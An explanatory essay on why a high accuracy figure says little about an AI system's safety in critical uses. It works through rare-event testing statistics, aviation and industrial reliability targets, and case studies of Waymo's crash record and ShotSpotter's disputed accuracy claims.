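# What a high accuracy figure shows when the true error rate is unmeasured and errors cannot be located

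## What an accuracy figure says and what critical uses require

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. It is the most common measure of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system classifies cases, and it is often the first thing a buyer learns about a new system. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases a year and its developer reports 99% accuracy. If that figure holds in use, the system makes 10,000 errors a year, or a little more than one an hour. Those errors hardly matter in a program that sorts holiday photographs. In a critical use, meaning one in which a single error can kill, injure or cause a large, irreversible loss, some of them may be disasters. The accuracy figure doesn't show whether there will be thousands of disasters or none.

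The developer's number is the headline accuracy: the single share of correct outputs that a developer or study reports. To get it, testers run the system on a set of cases and compare each output with the ground truth, the answer they take as correct. What they would like to know is something else. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, write it for image recognition as

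p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where N is the number of all images that the system could ever have to judge, and each p is 1 if the system is right about that image and 0 if it is wrong. They allow for weights, since some images turn up more often than others. With such weights, 1 − p̄ is the true error rate: the share of wrong outputs over the cases that the system actually meets in use. Nobody can compute it directly. By one conservative estimate that Goldman and Tsotsos cite, a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of modest size, so testers must make do with a sample (how large a sample is the next section's subject). The 10,000 errors therefore rest on an assumption. With a true error rate of 3% the same system would make 30,000, and its brochure would still read 99%.

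### Misses, false alarms and a program that always answers "no"

A system that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a "yes" where the truth is "no", and a miss is a "no" where the truth is "yes". Accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the invented system screens a million people a year for a disease that one in 1,000 of them has, so 1,000 are sick and 999,000 are healthy. Systems with very different numbers of false alarms and misses can then have the same accuracy.

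| System | Sick people found | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nearly all | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 99% |
| Finds half | 500 | 500 | 9,500 | 99% |
| Finds none | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 99% |
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

The program in the last row uses no information about the patients, yet it is right 999,000 times in 1,000,000 and is more accurate than the other three.

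Medical researchers have known for years that a model can score high accuracy on an uncommon outcome without being able to predict it. The review *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer* calls this the "accuracy paradox". If one patient in ten dies, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate. *Evaluating artificial intelligence-enabled medical tests in cardiology* describes a "Blind Cardiologist" who cannot see the heart traces but knows that about 2% of people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. By labelling a random 2% of the traces as atrial fibrillation, the cardiologist reaches 96.1% accuracy.

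Real diagnostic tasks have the same problem. In bone marrow smears from patients with suspected multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the plasma cells that decide the diagnosis may make up only 1 to 15 percent of the cells. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a model can score well on the other cells and do badly on these. Researchers still report accuracy for rare conditions, and *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests that this may partly explain why performance so often drops in real-life settings.

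Even the best system in the table raises 10,980 alarms, of which 990 are true, so its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is about 9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) derives this low precision from the rarity of the condition and warns that staff who chase ten false alarms for every true one may start to ignore the true ones.

Accuracy ranks systems properly when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) states this as an identity. If each error counts as a loss of ½ and R is the average loss per case, then accuracy = 1 − 2R, so the most accurate system also has the lowest average loss. When the two errors are not equally bad, a less accurate system can have the lower average loss. The always-"no" program is a better choice than the system that finds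 990 of the 1,000 sick people only if a miss is less bad than about ten false alarms, which is absurd for a deadly disease. The paper gives the example of criminal sentencing, where maximising accuracy means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. The European Union's AI Act contains an accuracy requirement, but neither the Act nor the existing technical standards prescribe which metric a developer should use in which context, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026).

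### Three open questions, and two senses of "in advance"

A better metric would repair the confusion of misses with false alarms. It would not by itself answer the questions that a critical user has to ask:

1. How often does the system fail in use?
2. Which of its outputs are wrong?
3. Can anyone drive the error rate close to zero?

An insurer that audits its old claims may know the error rate precisely but be unable to tell which of this morning's claims the system got wrong. Conversely, a hospital may have a good way of spotting doubtful outputs but no reliable count of how many errors occur each year. A developer who has raised a system's accuracy from 90% to 99% has shown that errors can fall tenfold. This is weak evidence that the same methods will reach 99.9999%, because the remaining errors are the ones those methods failed to remove.

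The question "Can we know about the errors in advance?" is also ambiguous. It may be about whether engineers know, before anyone uses the system, which kinds of input make it fail. Or it may be about whether a user knows, before acting on a particular output, that this output is wrong or likely to be wrong. Locating an error requires the second kind of knowledge.

Suppose that 50,000 of the hypothetical system's million cases are photographs taken at night, and that 8,000 of its 10,000 errors are among them. The error rate is then 16% at night and about 0.2% by day. An operator who learns this before deployment can have a person handle the night photographs, which cuts the system's own errors to 2,000. But the operator still cannot tell which 8,000 of the night answers are wrong without a signal for each output, such as a confidence score.

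A headline accuracy figure provides neither kind of knowledge. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Two agents may have the same success rate even though one fails on certain tasks every time and the other fails at random. Users can plan around the first agent's failures but not the second's. A success rate also doesn't distinguish a formatting mistake from the deletion of files.

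The standard way for engineers to record what they know before deployment is to specify an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they built the system. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train maker Alstom (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), cites a system that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set acceptable limits for brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the piece in the picture (up to 5 millimetres). A photograph outside those limits is itself a warning, but the system may still give a wrong answer for a photograph within them.

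### Targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers decide how rare a failure must be based on its consequences. For airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, permits a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill a small number of people, and about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which normally involves the loss of the aircraft.

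The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours rests on rough estimates from the 1960s. When British regulators certified Concorde, they estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these. That gave a ceiling of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 distinct ways, and divided the ceiling equally among them. So 10⁻⁹ per hour is the limit for each failure condition, and the limit for the aircraft as a whole is looser. Under a separate rule, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability.

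Much of the rest of industry uses IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill somebody about once in 10 years. A safety function that reduces this risk by a factor of 80 extends the interval to 800 years. This factor determines the function's safety integrity level, or SIL. Reductions of more than 10 and up to 100 count as SIL 1, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, up to 100,000 for SIL 4. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, such as the sensor, logic and valve that together keep a pressure vessel from bursting, so an AI model that forms part of one has no SIL of its own.

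The standard has separate limits for equipment that acts only on rare occasions and for equipment that works all the time. Goldman and Tsotsos list the highest failure rates it accepts:

| Level | Rare use: failures per use | Continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

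An emergency shut-off that has to act less than once a year and fails one time in 100 sits at the limit of SIL 2, so 99% does not look bad for rare use. The invented system, however, runs continuously and handles about 114 cases an hour. For continuous use, even SIL 1 allows only one dangerous failure in about eleven years. The system makes 10,000 errors a year. Most of them may be harmless, but if just one in 1,000 were dangerous, the system would still have ten dangerous failures a year, more than 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

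On the Copenhagen Metro, door control is a SIL 3 function, and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues put the usual target for AI models at 80 to 99% accuracy, which they judge too low for any SIL. They report that the railway industry currently limits AI to functions that are not safety-critical.

### The average case and the worst case

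The difference between the standards of machine learning and safety engineering is a main theme of *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The engineer George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said at a webinar that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", which means 99.9999999% accuracy (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The report compares that target with a score of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a picture, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone.

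The comparison is loose because errors per picture and failures per hour are different quantities, and a wrong label rarely causes a crash. The report also describes the field at the end of 2024, and its 97.0% comes from a 2019 model. But a better score leaves a large gap. Goldman and Tsotsos put the best ImageNet programs at about 99% when any of five guesses can count as the answer, and an error rate of one in 100 pictures is still ten million times 10⁻⁹.

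Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, instead attributed the disagreement to what each community measures. Machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high and the system must not hit a pedestrian or a worker. The night photographs are a small example of the difference. The average error rate is 1%, but it is 16% for a person who encounters the system only after dark, and improving daytime accuracy would not reduce that rate.

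The committee proposes designing the surrounding system so that the learned component's errors do less harm, rather than expecting the component to reach 10⁻⁹. A car can carry radar and lidar (ranging by laser) for when the camera fails. Or the component can output an uncertainty estimate for each case, so that the car slows down when uncertainty is high. The National Academies caution that methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs work only if the training data already varied in all the important ways that new inputs will, and engineers cannot check that assumption before deployment.

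### How far an average can guide a decision

One position is that a high accuracy figure is weak evidence of safety. The figure may come from cases unlike those the system handles in use, and it counts a fatal miss and a trivial false alarm as one error each. Even when it is exactly right, the error rate it implies can be many orders of magnitude above the relevant target. Goldman and Tsotsos hold that a performance figure shows nothing about safety until someone compares it with a real-world limit.

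The opposing position starts from the fact that every useful system and every person makes errors. The National Academies themselves say that there is no perfect safety, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on a tolerable level of risk. Setting that level too low keeps useful technology out of use. Human beings do not come near 10⁻⁹. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells operators of hazardous plants to assume that a person will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or at best one time in 100 where the designers have taken exceptional care. A rule against any component with a 1% error rate would therefore also exclude the control-room staff. Somebody still has to choose between imperfect options, and an average is often the best guide available.

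This second argument is right about decisions, and aviation supports it, since the FAA's one-in-a-billion figure is itself an average probability per flight hour. The argument gives less support to the usual accuracy figure, because the FAA's average counts one defined consequence per hour of exposure, and applicants must justify the assumptions and data behind it. Even then, the FAA does not accept the number alone, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

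## How many tests it takes to show that errors are rare

A limit such as one failure in a billion hours is useful only if someone can check whether a system meets it. The most direct check is to run the system and count its failures, but a run with no failures is compatible with many error rates. For example, a system that is wrong one time in 100 still has a 60% chance of getting 50 cases in a row right.

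Suppose that testers draw n cases at random from those the system will meet in use, that the true error rate is p, and that an error on one case makes an error on the next no more likely. The chance of a test without any errors is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large this chance is tiny, so a clean test is evidence against large values of p. By convention, testers rule out every value for which a clean test would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper limit:

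(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n unless n is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

Three hundred tests without an error are enough to support a claim of 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, and each additional nine in the claim requires ten times as many tests. The confidence level means that a system with an error rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true error rate is below 1%.

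### Ten errors in 1,000 tests, and none in ten

A developer who reports 99% accuracy has usually seen some errors. Suppose there were 10 in 1,000 tests. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is then about 0.5% to 1.8%. For the hypothetical system with a million cases a year, that is about 4,800 to 18,300 errors a year.

The relative width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many errors the testers saw. With x errors, the margin in each direction is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate. To know the error rate to within a fifth of its value, testers need to see about 96 errors. That takes about 9,600 tests if the system is wrong 1% of the time, and more if it is wrong less often.

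The cases that matter most may be a small part of the test. If one case in 100 is critical, 1,000 random tests contain about ten critical cases. If the system is 99% accurate overall and gets all ten right, the developer can truthfully report no errors on critical cases, but the upper limit on the error rate for those cases is 26%. A system with the 16% error rate of the night photographs in the previous section would get ten in a row right about one time in six. To bring the limit for critical cases below 1%, the system must get 299 of them right without an error. Testers would need almost 30,000 random cases to find that many, unless they collected critical cases on purpose.

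### Ten billion hours of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to the computers that control aircraft. Their example is a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. That is about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the FAA's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. If the failure rate is constant, the average time to a failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours.

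In life testing, engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions until they have seen enough failures to estimate the failure rate. The expected duration is the average time to failure, multiplied by the number of failures they want to see and divided by the number of copies. Even if they stopped at one failure, which is a very poor basis for an estimate, the test would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies, which would take about 114,000 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target, by running it without failure, would take three times as many hours.

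A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the target allows an error probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A program with 99.9999% accuracy per input would make an error about every 28 hours.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Engineers can test a system that acts rarely if each test runs quickly, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected time for the same target falls to 32 years for a system with one input an hour, 16 months for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. This exception matters more now than it did in 1993, because many AI models give occasional judgements rather than controlling something continuously, and engineers can run them on stored cases day and night.

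Even a system with one input a day needs about 420 million test cases, and somebody must know the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and that slower systems usually spend more time on each input. They also considered removing bugs and using redundant programs to get around the problem, but rejected both.

### A clean record and the next failure

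Testers usually want to know about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who begins with no opinion about it, so that every rate is equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, high rates have become less plausible than low ones, and averaging over all of them gives the probability of a further t hours without a failure:

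P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should assign a probability of one half to another 1,000 hours without one, one in 11 to another 10,000, and about one in 1,000 to another million. To reach a probability of one half for the next billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that an observer with no prior opinion is artificial, so they also worked out what an observer would have to believe before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for 1,000 hours in a test without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the program meets this requirement must already have given it a 45.8% chance of lasting a million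 hours. In another, the figure was 49.9%. Almost all of the observer's confidence came from what they believed before the test.

The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not extravagant. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Like the National Academies' committee three decades later, they would rather design the surrounding system so that software does not have to be this reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms would have to provide the rest of the protection.

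### Two hundred and seventy-five million miles

Driving is the use of AI with the largest public record of this kind. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, contains a calculation that shaped the discussion. It begins with human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If every mile is a test and a death is a failure, human driving is 99.9999989% reliable.

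By the rule of three, an autonomous fleet must then drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

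These are minimum distances, because they assume that no failure occurs. If deaths occur, estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. A test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test-driving the cars before release.

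In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objected to RAND's assumption of a fleet of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400. The arithmetic is right, and real fleets have long been larger than 100 cars. But a company that puts 100,000 cars on public roads has already decided to release them. The miles they drive can later show whether that decision was right, but they can't justify making it.

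### Evidence about the design

Plain counting uses only how far a car has driven and leaves out everything else engineers know about it. Strigini and colleagues have replied to RAND with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and then updates these probabilities with test results. Few people can justify such detailed starting probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when the test contains no failures. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the set of probabilities that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

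Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. The assessor believes with confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, here a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can be better than about one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines can fail. Let p be the human rate. If n miles pass without a death, the least favourable possibility is that a good car only just meets its goal and a bad car is only just worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then very nearly

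θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

The first factor is the evidence from before the road test, and the second is the evidence from driving. A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence from driving has to multiply the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor with θ = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9, so it has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure.

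So good evidence about the design can save about 200 million miles of road testing, but only if it justifies 90% confidence, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a fairly simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, and they can look at how often systems that passed similar verification later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A headline accuracy figure for the learned part of the car provides none of this evidence, so a developer with nothing else to offer is closer to the case of θ = 0.1.

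The method also requires much more driving after a failure than the classical calculation does. After one death, supporting a claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles even with θ = 0.9, compared with 243 million in the classical calculation. And no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a death rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor started with no belief about any lower rate.

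The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings do not change and that each mile is independent of the others. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong, but finds the calculation useful because a claim that fails under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. The records must also be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

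### Waymo's record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

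| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

All three reductions are statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The last row is based on only three crashes, but the same method that gave 0.5% to 1.8% for ten errors puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. That reduction has also been stable, at 92% after 170 million miles in Waymo's March 2026 update and 94% after 220 million in its June update.

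Differences in common outcomes reached statistical significance long before differences in rare ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which Waymo's researchers could already report, after 7.1 million miles, 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human benchmarks. RAND's enormous distances are those needed to detect small differences in very rare events, and Waymo's differences are large.

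The evidence is weaker for smaller groups of crashes. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both cities. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence of a lower rate there. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a driver no better than average would have had none about 15% of the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles in Atlanta, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Waymo's lower rates of injuries and airbag deployments in Atlanta are statistically significant because those events are more frequent.

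The averages also combine crash types with very different reductions. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Waymo has had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant difference.

Waymo has not shown a significant reduction in deaths. It says it has not driven enough miles to do so, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of RAND's threshold. One death would raise the distance needed for the same claim to about 435 million miles. Assessors would also have to agree on which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August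 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death came after the period these figures cover and outside the five areas. Waymo may not be to blame for it, but RAND's human rate includes deaths of every kind.

### Software updates

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo says it combines them in its comparison because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, recent versions account for most of the distance, and researchers treated earlier technologies such as automatic emergency braking the same way. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but a passenger today depends on the current version.

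Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record carries over to a new one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain that version B is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than version A needed. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's design, but for B has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

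Waymo's totals allow a rough check on its recent software. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, its cars drove about 50 million miles. The expected number of serious crashes rose from about 50 to about 58, while Waymo's count apparently stayed at three. Some police reports may have arrived too late to be included, but there is no sign that the newer software is worse on this measure. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a serious decline in safety should become visible within months, although an increase in deaths would take years to detect.

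An update can also fail to remove a fault without affecting the crash rate. Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo said it had fully deployed corrected software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo's stated deployment date. *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a registry entry in The Machine Record, gives this account and also cites Waymo's statement that no collisions had occurred. Without a collision, none of these incidents appears in the table above.

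### Better than which drivers?

The result also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison. Waymo uses all drivers of passenger vehicles in its areas, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure the change from present conditions. It would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of insurance claims in which a stricter benchmark made little difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

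Other choices have larger effects. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The unit of counting can matter even more. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile, rather than with human-driven crashed vehicles per mile, makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and its comparison excludes freeways and includes no significant driving in snow.

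An independent study found a smaller reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research institute, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a person would typically have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles at 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure, so the 68% figure is lower mostly because it includes less serious crashes. Both studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver in the places where they operate.

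IIHS could calculate an error rate only for Waymo. NHTSA requires companies to report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

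## Errors that are never recorded or are graded wrongly

A crash leaves damaged cars and often a police report, but most AI errors leave no such trace. A wrong sentence in a patient's notes enters the count only if somebody notices it and reports it, and whoever keeps the count agrees that it is wrong. If a fraction r of all errors gets through these steps, then

true error rate = reported error rate / r

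Suppose users notice half of a system's errors and report a fifth of those they notice. Then r, the share of errors that are reported, is one in ten, and a reported error rate of 2.5% means a true error rate of 25%. A larger sample makes the reported rate more precise but gives no information about r. Waymo uses the same calculation, with r = 0.68, to correct for crashes by human drivers that are never reported to the police.

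### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire in more than 160 American cities. Software filters out sounds that clearly aren't gunfire and calculates where the rest came from. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs the network, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The company's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims*, written to answer a group that wants cities to drop the system, puts ShotSpotter's accuracy at 97% and its false positive rate at 0.5%.

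Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company hired Edgeworth to do, reports an accuracy of 97.69% for the gunshot detection system from 2019 to 2021. Of 672,496 alerts, 0.36% were recorded as false, or about 2,400 in three years. Both figures are based on customers' complaints. A police department that suspects a false alert, a missed shooting or a wrong location can report it to the company, whose staff then decide whether there was an error. An alert that nobody questions counts as correct.

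To account for customers who might rarely report errors, Edgeworth removed the 5% of customers with the lowest reporting rates, and then the lowest 10%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The drop was just as small when Edgeworth kept these customers but assumed that they had reported as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile, and that every extra report was a real error. So a few police departments that rarely report errors do not explain the 97% figure. But Edgeworth compared customers only with one another. If every department reported exactly one error in ten, both tests would give the same result, and the true accuracy would be about 77%.

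SoundThinking replies that customers have a financial reason to report errors, because its contracts guarantee at least 90% accuracy and fees go down if the system falls short. In New York this reason does not extend to false alarms. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, the contract there defines performance as

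alerts / (alerts + shootings that the system missed or wrongly dismissed)

A false alarm counts as an alert, so it raises the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, for a score of 78% (105 of 135). Another 165 false alarms from firecrackers would have raised the score to the 90% target.

The number of misses is also uncertain, because the police learn of a missed shooting only from a 911 call or a patrol. Edgeworth cites an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. If people reported only 12% of the gunfire that ShotSpotter missed in Manhattan that month, there were 250 misses rather than 30, and the score was really 30%. That score is probably too low, because the estimate comes from a study of ShotSpotter's own data, in which false alarms look like unreported gunfire. Of the 122 alerts that New York police confirmed as shootings in June 2023, 73% also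 had a 911 call. If people reported missed gunfire at that rate, the Manhattan score would be 72%. That is probably too high, since a 911 call was one of the things that allowed the police to confirm a shooting.

### Alerts that the police could not confirm

The Comptroller's auditors also looked at what officers found when they arrived. In the eight months they sampled from July 2022 to June 2023, the police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. The results for June 2023 were:

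| Outcome at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Chicago's figures are similar. Its Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, and police had recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024). Another 8,346 alerts have no recorded outcome, and if these are excluded, the share with evidence is 10.9%. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue in *The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* that customers' error reports are no substitute for testing, and they cite 45,620 alerts as cases in which police found no evidence, including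 the 8,346 with no recorded outcome.

Some of the roughly 90% of alerts that went unconfirmed may have been real gunfire. SoundThinking points out that officers may arrive late or have little time to search, that a shooter may pick up the shell casings, and that witnesses leave or refuse to talk. New York's police add that later investigation may confirm a shooting, although they keep no record of how often this happens. A pilot project in Durham, North Carolina, gives these explanations some support. Its published percentages imply that police confirmed about 16% of the incidents with a ShotSpotter alert and about 34% of those with a 911 call, so officers usually found no proof of gunfire even when a person had reported it.

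SoundThinking says that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. This argument is circular, because the dispute is about how often alerts are right. The recording behind the alert is better evidence. Independent experts could listen to a random sample of these recordings, mixed with known gunshots and firecrackers, without being told which were which.

Until someone does this, the June 2023 data show only that between 5% of alerts (if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire) and 87% (if none was) were false. For the figure to be 5%, police must have found evidence at only about one in seven real shootings. Even 5% is 14 times the 0.36% in Edgeworth's audit, though the audit covers earlier years and all of the company's customers.

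Misses are easier to count where a second record exists. In the Durham pilot area, someone was wounded or killed in 52 shootings, and people called 911 about 50 of them. ShotSpotter sent an alert for 26 of the 52. The company doesn't claim to detect gunfire indoors, but the evaluators attributed eight of the 26 misses to human or system error. If the other 18 were all shootings the system wasn't designed to detect, it missed 8 of the 34 it should have detected, or 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 40%.

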